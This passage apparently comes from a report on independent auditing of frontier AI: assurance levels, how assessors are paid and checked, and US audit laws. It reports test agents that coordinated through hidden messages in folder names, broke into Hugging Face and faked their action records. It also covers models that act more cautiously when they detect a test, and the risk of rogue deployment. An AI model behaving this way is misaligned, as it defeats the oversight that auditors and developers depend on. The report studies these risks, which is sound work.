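| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer claims, "We protect our model weights against theft." Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues' descriptions of each level suggest what an auditor could conclude about this claim, although they do not work through it themselves.

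An AAL-1 auditor relies mostly on the company's documents and formal statements. The auditor also tests the system through an interface like the one customers use, with additional access such as the ability to switch off safety filters. These tests can reveal dangerous abilities but not who can copy the weights. The auditor might conclude that the security policy has no obvious gaps and that the staff interviewed described the same rules. If staff ignored the policy, the auditor would probably not find out. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such limited work would not count as an audit in some other fields.

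At AAL-2, the auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence. For the weights, that could mean checking access logs, reading about past incidents and having specialists try to break in. The auditor might then report that the controls worked on the servers sampled. Such an audit detects carelessness much better than concealment. If the auditor checks 20 of 200 servers at random, and 20 of the 200 have the wrong security settings, the auditor has an 89% chance of finding at least one. If the company has instead hidden an extra copy of the weights on a single server, the chance of checking that server is 10%, or zero if the company leaves it off the list the auditor samples from.

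AAL-3 is designed to close most of that gap. Auditors stay for years, can examine any system or decision, and run automated monitoring. They could conclude that they can see every approved copy of the weights and have found no unexplained transfer. They would still be assuming that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. A company that had secretly tampered with the monitoring could deceive them.

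An AAL-4 conclusion should hold even if the company is determined to cheat. Several independent teams would inspect the hardware, make unannounced visits and offer rewards to employees who report theft or hidden computing. The teams could then say that they would have detected copying by any method known to them, even if the company had tried to hide it. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

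The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet feasible, mainly because auditors cannot be sure they have seen everything. An employee could carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and proving that nobody did so is much harder than checking a log. One remedy is to account for all of a company's computing power, so that little is left for a secret model. Methods for this, and for monitoring a developer continuously without exposing its secrets, are still immature. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

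A higher level means more confidence in the conclusion, which may still be unfavorable to the company. An AAL-3 auditor could report with great confidence that a developer's security is poor. A buyer who sees only "AAL-3" in an advertisement would know how thorough the audit was but not what the auditors found.

### What assessors do now

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best that assessors had achieved by the start of 2026. Most assessors had the same access as ordinary customers. The few with early access seldom had more than a few weeks, and they worked under confidential contracts that each developer negotiated separately. Assessors tested models' abilities much more often than they examined security or management. Developers also sometimes swapped in a weaker model when their servers were busy, without telling the assessor, who could then publish results for the wrong model.

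miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected examples of how long testers had. METR, a non-profit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI, spent three weeks on OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, had eight days for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The testers had different tasks, so these figures do not show that the time is shrinking, but all three are well short of the months that AAL-2 requires.

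With so little time, assessors have to rely on what the developer tells them. For GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a one-month pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model generates while working through a problem. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) summarises its conclusion that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without human knowledge. Tests of public products could hardly have supported that conclusion, because it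 depends on how the companies use and monitor agents internally.

Outside reviewers have also criticised the developers that gave them access. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found most of the evidence clearly presented. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of another Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were not detailed enough.

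Such reviews depend on the developer's cooperation. METR takes no payment for them but accepts free access and usage credits from developers, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised Anthropic's commitments to third-party audits and OpenAI's external testing. These arrangements are still mostly voluntary.

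### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what outsiders can learn from unusually good access and what they can still miss.

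The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to use a particular software flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test designers estimated that 30–40% of the programs were impossible to break into this way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but one with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for others in the names of folders on a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

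METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the inquiry, including which models took part, what they did and why, how they worked together, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. The inquiry excluded the agents' use of similar message boards in training since May and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators were not asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. The inquiry was closer to an accident investigation than an audit because it had no standard to judge the company against.

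Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They interviewed nine researchers and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

The original plan was a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 records that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 records from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. To check the larger collection, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is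 a useful test of completeness, but it covered only the message board that OpenAI had supplied, and a few agents also communicated elsewhere.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored, rather than to steal the answers. They had already worked out how to generate the flags, but believed a scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, they studied how to fake their records. About 7% of the records METR examined contained faked actions, all in small and fairly obvious experiments. An auditor who relies on logs therefore has to ask whether the AI system could have altered them, as well as whether the company did.

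The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators analysed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues estimate that an entire AAL-1 audit costs $300,000–600,000. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (small chunks of text) a minute. An investigator with less help from the company could not have done the same work in six days.

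About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on GPT-5.6 Sol itself. Stan (2026) pointed out this overlap and the free credits in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where METR also posted *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called the method unacceptable if models really are scheming together. METR raised the same concern. It did not catch the model lying, but could not rule it out. It found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing. In one case, the model's summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. Using another developer's model would have reduced the risk of collusion, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its records.

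OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version, apart from a general account of the inquiry's scope and terms. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR countered this power by stating on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admitted that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had affected its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its findings.

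OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the 91-page independent analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen that account in advance and did not check its claims. Readers could easily assume that the independent investigators had approved both documents.

The inquiry had more access to raw evidence and staff than a typical AAL-1 assessment, but it was too short and too narrow for AAL-2. It gives the public good evidence about what the agents did that week, but almost none about whether OpenAI could now stop them from doing it again.

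### Tests that measure the wrong thing

ExploitGym also shows how a test can fail to measure the ability it was built to measure. If 35% of tasks are impossible, an honest agent with perfect hacking skills would score 65%, while a less skilled agent that submitted generated flags could score 100%. A reader might conclude that the honest agent was only moderately dangerous.

Scores can also be too low if testers fail to draw out the model's full abilities, so the worst behaviour they find is only a minimum for what it could do. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods, decide before testing what counts as success, and check that the tested version matches the one in use. They would also require developers to promise not to train on the auditors' questions.

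Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In August 2026, the research group Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an employee of an AI developer. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their chains of thought that they had recognised the person, but newer ones did not, which makes the problem harder to detect.

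Suppose a model breaks its rules in 1% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and follows its rules in all of those. In 1,000 tests, the auditor should expect to see one violation instead of ten, and has a 37% chance of seeing none. Running 10,000 tests would only make the auditor more confident in a figure that is ten times too low.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Records of real use would help, if the company can protect its users' privacy. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling does not let auditors anticipate new problems. If a model has never had the chance to copy its own weights, for example, the records will show no attempts to do so. Auditors therefore need both samples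 of real use and deliberate tests, and should treat a large difference between the results as a warning.

### When a conclusion expires

An audit's conclusion, like a certificate, can become outdated when the developer changes the system. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit state the conditions under which its findings hold. For the claim about weights, the auditor might write, "Valid for the two data centres we inspected, until the company stores weights elsewhere or changes who can copy them." If a condition no longer held, the finding would automatically stop being valid until an auditor had reviewed it.

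Auditors would check different parts of the company at different intervals. A thorough review of management and security culture once or twice a year may be enough. A new training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would cover things that can change within hours, such as a model's settings and how it responds to users.

METR has made a similar proposal for incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants developers to log agents' misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would look for the motives behind the behaviour and how those motives arose in training. The Hugging Face inquiry looked for the motives but did not examine how they arose in training.

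Deciding which changes should trigger a review is harder. Auditors would never finish if every small edit counted, but a rule that covered only new models would let a developer give an old model access to powerful tools and keep its audit result. Brundage and colleagues say the field has not agreed on a threshold. Outsiders can detect some changes by regularly sending a model the same questions and comparing its answers, but researchers have barely studied whether this would reveal a new filter or a change to the model's instructions. For now, auditors would mostly have to trust developers to report such changes.

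### Secrecy, security and delay

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Criminals could use a leaked copy of a model's weights, and details of biological weapons tests could help someone build a weapon. Privacy and export laws restrict some data. An auditor who works for several developers could also carry ideas from one to another, even by accident.

Other industries have ways of sharing sensitive information that could reduce these risks. Auditors can work at the company's offices on monitored computers, or divide the material so that no one sees all of it. Companies planning a merger often use "clean teams", whose members may read a rival's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. OpenAI has already let three outsiders read more than a thousand unredacted records during its own investigation, so secrecy alone is a poor reason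 to refuse deep access.

More technical methods could protect both sides. In a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer's hardware, an auditor can test a model without seeing its weights, and the developer cannot see the test questions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Another method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a company prove a specific fact about its system mathematically without revealing anything else, but it still takes too much computing power for large-scale use.

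None of these methods determines what the auditor can publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The law professor Lilian Edwards, quoted by Krywko, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

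METR's statements about redactions are a partial answer, because someone who has read the full version tells the public whether the cuts matter. They are less useful when a company leaves evidence out of even the full version. Anthropic's report on automated research relied heavily on non-public tests and monitoring that it only summarised. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says METR did not review whether leaving this material out was appropriate. Reviewers could be asked to judge such omissions as well as redactions.

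Evaluators placed inside a company would have easier access to its staff, which Chiodo considers more important than access to documents. He says that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none. But he and Edwards warn that evaluators who share an office and social life with the staff will find it harder to criticise them. Rotating the evaluators and having outsiders oversee them would help, though rotation removes people who have learned how the company works.

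The remaining objection is delay, since a developer that releases a model every few months cannot wait several months for an AAL-2 audit each time. But much of the work concerns security and management, which auditors can examine between releases, leaving only what is new about each model to test. Deciding when to run those tests is harder. If auditors wait until just before the public release, staff may already have been using the model for weeks, as they did with Mythos Preview. Testing before internal use would reduce that risk but slow the developer's own research, so developers are likely to resist it more.

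## Who pays the assessors, and who checks them?

An auditor with access to a developer's secrets must still be willing to report bad news about that developer, even when the developer is its customer. Most commercial assessors work under the auditee-pays model, in which the assessed company chooses and pays its assessor. The company can look for a lenient assessor, and an assessor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reserves the term "third party" for reviewers who have no contract with the company they assess. By that definition, a testing firm hired by a vendor is not a third party, although it could be one under the ISO/IEC vocabulary.

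### How payment bends results

Shopping for an assessor can mislead buyers even if every assessor is honest. Suppose each assessor has a 10% chance of mistakenly passing a booking agent that should fail. A vendor that hires five assessors and shows buyers only the best result has a 41% chance of getting a certificate it does not deserve (1 − 0.9⁵, if the mistakes are independent). Repeat business makes this worse, because assessors that pass more agents win more work from vendors.

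Payment may also sway assessors who believe they are fair. Companies buy carbon offsets to compensate for their emissions, and the projects that sell them choose and pay the auditors who confirm the benefits. *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (Giles and Coglianese, 2025) reports that more than 80% of the credits issued might not reflect real reductions. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) describes the two researchers' study of 95 projects whose benefits earlier work had found to be greatly overstated. Of the still-active auditors approved by Verra, the largest registry, 64% had validated at least one of these projects. Because the study included only overstated projects, it does not measure how often auditors go wrong, but it suggests that the problem extends well beyond a few rogue firms. According to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding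 Carbon Offsets* (2025), the researchers blame financial incentives and an unconscious bias towards the client.

The most famous failure of a paid auditor is Arthur Andersen's work for Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 after hiding large debts. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other work outside the audit. The $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing Enron. But Enron was one of the most important clients of Andersen's Houston office, which ran the audit. A large assessor's concern for its reputation may therefore do little to restrain employees who depend on a particular customer.

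Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, because bond issuers paid them and could switch to another agency. The agencies gave top grades to many bonds built from risky mortgages. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of how business interests affected ratings. One found that an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt more accurately than its business team, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

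### The Gujarat experiment

The clearest evidence that auditors' incentives matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories have had to submit yearly audits since 1996. An auditor measures pollution at the plant in three seasons and reports to the state regulator. The rules required audit teams to have relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), while a full audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

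Duflo, Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, of which they randomly placed 233 under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system ran for two years and had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
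3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also visited plants still audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust and soot from boilers, but the colleges' readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant looks compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

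Under the new system, false reports fell by 80%, to about 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly when the plant had not chosen them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad firms with good ones.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' network, puts the reduction at 28%. It came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened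 closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also widen the difference between the two groups. If the researchers cap the most extreme readings, the difference shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state. Plants still pay for the audits, but at a fixed price, and they can no longer choose their auditor.

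### What carries over to AI

The experiment supports taking the choice of assessor away from the assessed company, but it can't show which part of the package mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that higher fees alone would have changed little, because an auditor whom nobody checks can take the extra money without auditing any better. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, although the researchers did not test them separately.

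Backchecks are harder to copy for AI systems. In Gujarat, a college could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet a few days later. An inspector could do nearly the same with the hospital's booking agent if the vendor had kept the tested version. But if the assessor reported 2 failures in 200 emergency calls and the inspector found 6 in 200 new ones, that threefold difference could easily be due to chance.

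Rechecking reports deters assessors less if a recheck can miss a false report. Suppose an assessor gains $100,000 by passing a bad agent, and an inspector rechecks one report in five. If a recheck always exposes a false report, any penalty above $500,000 should deter the assessor. But if rechecks expose only a quarter of false reports, the penalty must exceed $2 million, which may be more than a small assessor is worth.

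Sending agents with known faults to the assessors would avoid this problem, because the inspector would already know which faults an honest report should include. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which a supervisor secretly changes something and checks whether the person being supervised reports it. Such changes are fairly easy to make in software, though awkward to make in a factory's waste water.

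None of this works for a claim such as "the developer's safeguards are adequate", because there is no correct measurement to check it against. Random assignment is also harder for frontier developers, because few assessors are qualified and each needs time to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex clients. Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because a regulator acted on them. If no regulator, customer or insurer responds to an unfavourable AI audit, a more honest auditor will produce better information but may not make systems safer.

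### Five ways to check an assessor

| Method | What it checks | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Whether a firm is competent, impartial and consistent | There are few detailed standards to check it against |
| Professional registration | An individual's knowledge and conduct | A qualified person can still please a client |
| Public inspection | Whether finished audits have enough evidence behind them | Inspectors need expertise and access to confidential files |
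| Legal liability | Whether a careless report caused harm | Cases are slow and causes are hard to prove |
| Publication | Assessors' results and disciplinary records | Readers may lack the context to judge them |

Accreditation and registration can keep out incompetent assessors, but Gujarat's auditors already had qualifications and official certificates. The new system added regular checks of their work, which a public inspector also carries out. In 2002, after Enron's collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of public companies. The PCAOB decides which firms can do these audits, inspects their work, investigates misconduct and imposes fines.

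PCAOB inspectors examine selected audits to check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion. They don't have to know a company's true profit to notice that the auditor never confirmed its bank balance. This approach suits AI because an inspector could see that an assessor had approved a developer's safeguards after reading only the developer's own summary, even if nobody can say exactly how safe the model is. Such inspections would require a law or contract that lets inspectors read the assessor's files, including any developer secrets in them.

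Congress continued to let companies pay their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the American securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues say that monitoring of auditors is weak in many markets. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to examine enough audits, and impose large enough penalties, to outweigh the value of a repeat contract to the auditor.

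Liability can punish assessors that inspectors miss, but usually too late to help the people who relied on the report. By the time a jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing the Enron investigation, investors had already lost their money. The firm all but disappeared, and thousands of its employees who had nothing to do with Enron lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Small AI assessors could go bankrupt before paying much compensation. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends requiring them to carry professional indemnity insurance once insurers offer suitable policies.

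Partnership on AI also recommends public registers of assessors, peer review, a reporting channel for whistleblowers and publication of disciplinary decisions. California has chosen a registry for AI auditors. A register helps a hospital most if it records which assessors have broken the rules as well as which have joined.

### Britain starts with the professionals

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to improve AI assessors: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes they use, such as a method for auditing bias, or having UKAS accredit whole firms. It chose to start with individuals because it judged the market too immature for the other two. Accreditation needs standards that mostly do not exist yet, and certifying a process could imply agreement on best practice where there is none. Cost was another concern. Certification under the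 Common Criteria, a cybersecurity scheme, took an average of six months to a year, and many firms stayed out because of the expense.

The choice makes sense given the shortage of skills. Assessors told the government that they struggled to find people who understood machine learning, law and AI governance, and they relied on in-house training because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use. But registration does not change who pays. A registered auditor whose employer depends on one large customer faces the same pressure as before, unless somebody inspects the work and can remove the auditor from the register. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, adds that how assessors do the work matters as much as who does it.

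Progress has been slow. The government launched a consortium in June 2026 for an initial year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS, the British professional body for computing, leads the group, which includes UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. BSI already sells AI audits, so it has a commercial interest in the skills it helps to define. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the first year's work, including a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information assessors need from clients. A professional register will probably be used to show who follows the code. *One year on*, published in September 2026 by the technology trade association techUK, described the code and framework as still in progress.

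The roadmap also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026. In January, NPL announced that it would run a new Centre for AI Measurement, which it called a cornerstone of the fund. The government awarded NPL the contract directly, for four years from April, at a value of £10.5 million before tax (Find a Tender, 2026). If all of that money comes from the £11 million, as ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* seems to imply, very little remains for anyone else. In September, techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The centre could still help with backchecks, because its tasks include developing performance measures for AI systems, which inspectors need before they can show that an assessor's result is wrong.

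Before the roadmap appeared, Groves and colleagues, from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, studied professionalisation by interviewing 15 professionals and experts in assurance, model evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each and how to apply it. They generally supported certification but disagreed about who should provide it, and some worried that certification would not make assessors' work more consistent or effective. Some also felt that standards narrow an assessment to whatever the standard covers.

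Groves and colleagues recommend a separate certification track for each specialism, because an assessor of financial systems needs different knowledge from an assessor of social media. For the hospital, evidence that an assessor understands medical emergencies would be more useful than a general "AI auditor" title. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how common these views are, but the disagreement over who should certify assessors is a practical obstacle to any register. The interviewees also expected regulation and market demand to drive professionalisation, so a voluntary register may attract few members until customers or regulators ask for it.

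### Who else could pay?

| Who pays | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All AI companies, through a levy | No assessor depends on a single customer | Companies can lobby to cut the levy or influence how it is spent |
| A pool that assigns assessors | Companies cannot shop for leniency | Companies can leave unless the law makes them take part |
| Insurers | They lose money if an assessor misses a costly fault | They may ignore harm that their policies do not cover |
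| Buyers or investors | They want accurate results | Each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay |
| Government, through a public assessor | The assessor does not need to win customers | It depends on budgets, political support and access |

A levy and a pool work best together, because the levy raises the money and the pool determines who does the work. A levy that refunded companies for assessors they had chosen would leave the main conflict of interest in place. Insurers have a better reason than vendors to want strict assessors, but only if they carry enough of the risk. Whether they do is the main point in dispute over AIUC. Donations are another option, but donors can lose interest, and a non-profit may still need help from developers, such as the free credits OpenAI gave METR.

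Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, so a pool that audited five frontier developers once a year would need at least $5 million. The developers could easily afford that, so money is probably not the main obstacle. Somebody would also need the authority to assign the auditors and penalise developers that refused them access. Assigning every assessor would be cumbersome for thousands of small vendors. It may be more practical to let these vendors choose assessors from a register and have inspectors recheck a random sample of the reports.

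A public assessor avoids commercial pressure but not political pressure. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but it has no legal power to make developers give it access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. An assessor that relies on goodwill also has some reason to avoid offending developers, even if they don't pay it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help set requirements for private British assessors, and UKAS could then check whether assessors meet them. This would make the institute less dependent on early access, but they acknowledge that the institute would need a wider mandate and that the work could overstretch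 its technical staff.

### Too few people to choose from

All these arrangements depend on people who can find faults in advanced AI systems, and developers usually pay them more than assessors or governments do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the AI Security Institute has recruited well despite paying less than the private sector, but the British government found that smaller assurance firms struggle to attract and keep skilled staff.

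Many of the people with the right experience gained it at the companies they now assess. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the AI Security Institute. Such people know where a developer's records are likely to be and which assurances to doubt. They may also have friends at the company, or own shares whose value depends on the audit. An assessor who hopes to work for a developer later also has a reason to soften criticism of it.

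Accounting had the same problem at Enron, whose chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had come from its auditor, Andersen. The law that created the PCAOB now bars a firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top executives or finance chiefs worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. AI assessors could adopt a similar waiting period, but a broad ban would exclude too many people in such a small field. Suppose a country has 30 people who can lead a frontier audit, and 12 of them have worked for one of four developers in the past two years. Banning all 12 from every frontier audit would remove 40% of the leaders. If the ban covered only their former employers, and three of them came from each developer, every developer would still have 27 possible leaders. Former employees would also have to sell any shares they held in the companies they audit, and assessors would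 have to disclose job talks with a developer before starting work on its audit.

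## What have laws on AI audits achieved so far?

American lawmakers have begun to pass laws that require AI audits, keep unqualified assessors out of the market, and require publication of the results, but most of these laws have yet to take effect. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and its law is the only one described here that has produced any audits. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. California will approve and register assessors, but companies will not have to hire them.

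### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. Each year, an employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias and must post the results on its website. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a hospital's tool screens 200 women and 100 men for nursing jobs and puts forward 60 women and 40 men, the selection rates are 30% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.75. The federal guidelines of 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination.

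Every auditor does the same calculation, which makes results easier to compare, but the ratio is easy to misread. If the tool had screened only 20 women and 10 men and selected six of the women and four of the men, the ratio would also be 0.75. Selecting one man fewer would raise it to 1. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 in a large sample but would be useless for finding good nurses. Because the audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, it can also fail to detect that a tool rejects older or disabled applicants.

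The law also sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool scores 0.75 has to publish the figure but can keep using the tool, unless another law forbids it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studied auditors' experiences of the law, considers this a basic flaw in the law's design. The institute could identify only about 20 employers in the city that had published an audit.

Lucas Wright and colleagues found similar numbers in *Null Compliance*, published in 2024. Their 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not conclude that the other 373 employers had broken the law, because it covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that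 its recruiters have the final say, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, because employers that consider themselves exempt do not have to say so.

The city did little to check for breaches of the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city department that enforces it. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years, perhaps because rejected applicants seldom know that software played a part. It had also checked 32 companies and found one apparent breach. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches.

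A fixed calculation achieved little because employers could decide that the law did not apply to them, and nobody checked closely. If every large employer had been required to declare whether it used a covered tool, and to give a reason for claiming any exemption, it would have been much easier to tell why some had published no audit.

### Illinois will audit the largest developers

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had similar laws on frontier developers, but only Illinois requires an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

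The duty applies to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The booking agent's vendor would almost certainly be too small, but the developer of the underlying model might qualify. Because the threshold is based on computing rather than danger, a developer that achieved the same abilities with less computing could avoid the audit.

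From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer sets its danger thresholds, applies safeguards, protects model weights and handles risks from models it uses internally. The yearly audit begins on the same date or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these duties and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. This resembles certifying a company more than certifying a system. The Act does not tell the auditor to test a model, and each developer writes its own thresholds. One developer might set its threshold at a model that doubles a novice's chance of making a biological weapon, while another sets it at a tenfold increase.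 A model that triples the chance would cross only the first threshold, but both developers could follow their frameworks fully and receive equally good audit reports.

The audit also covers developers' duty not to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could lead auditors to check more thoroughly. If a developer states that its model cannot help a novice make a weapon, a conscientious auditor would want to see the tests behind that statement, though a less demanding one might only confirm that the developer published it. The audit does not have to check whether developers report serious incidents within 72 hours, because that duty is in a different part of the Act.

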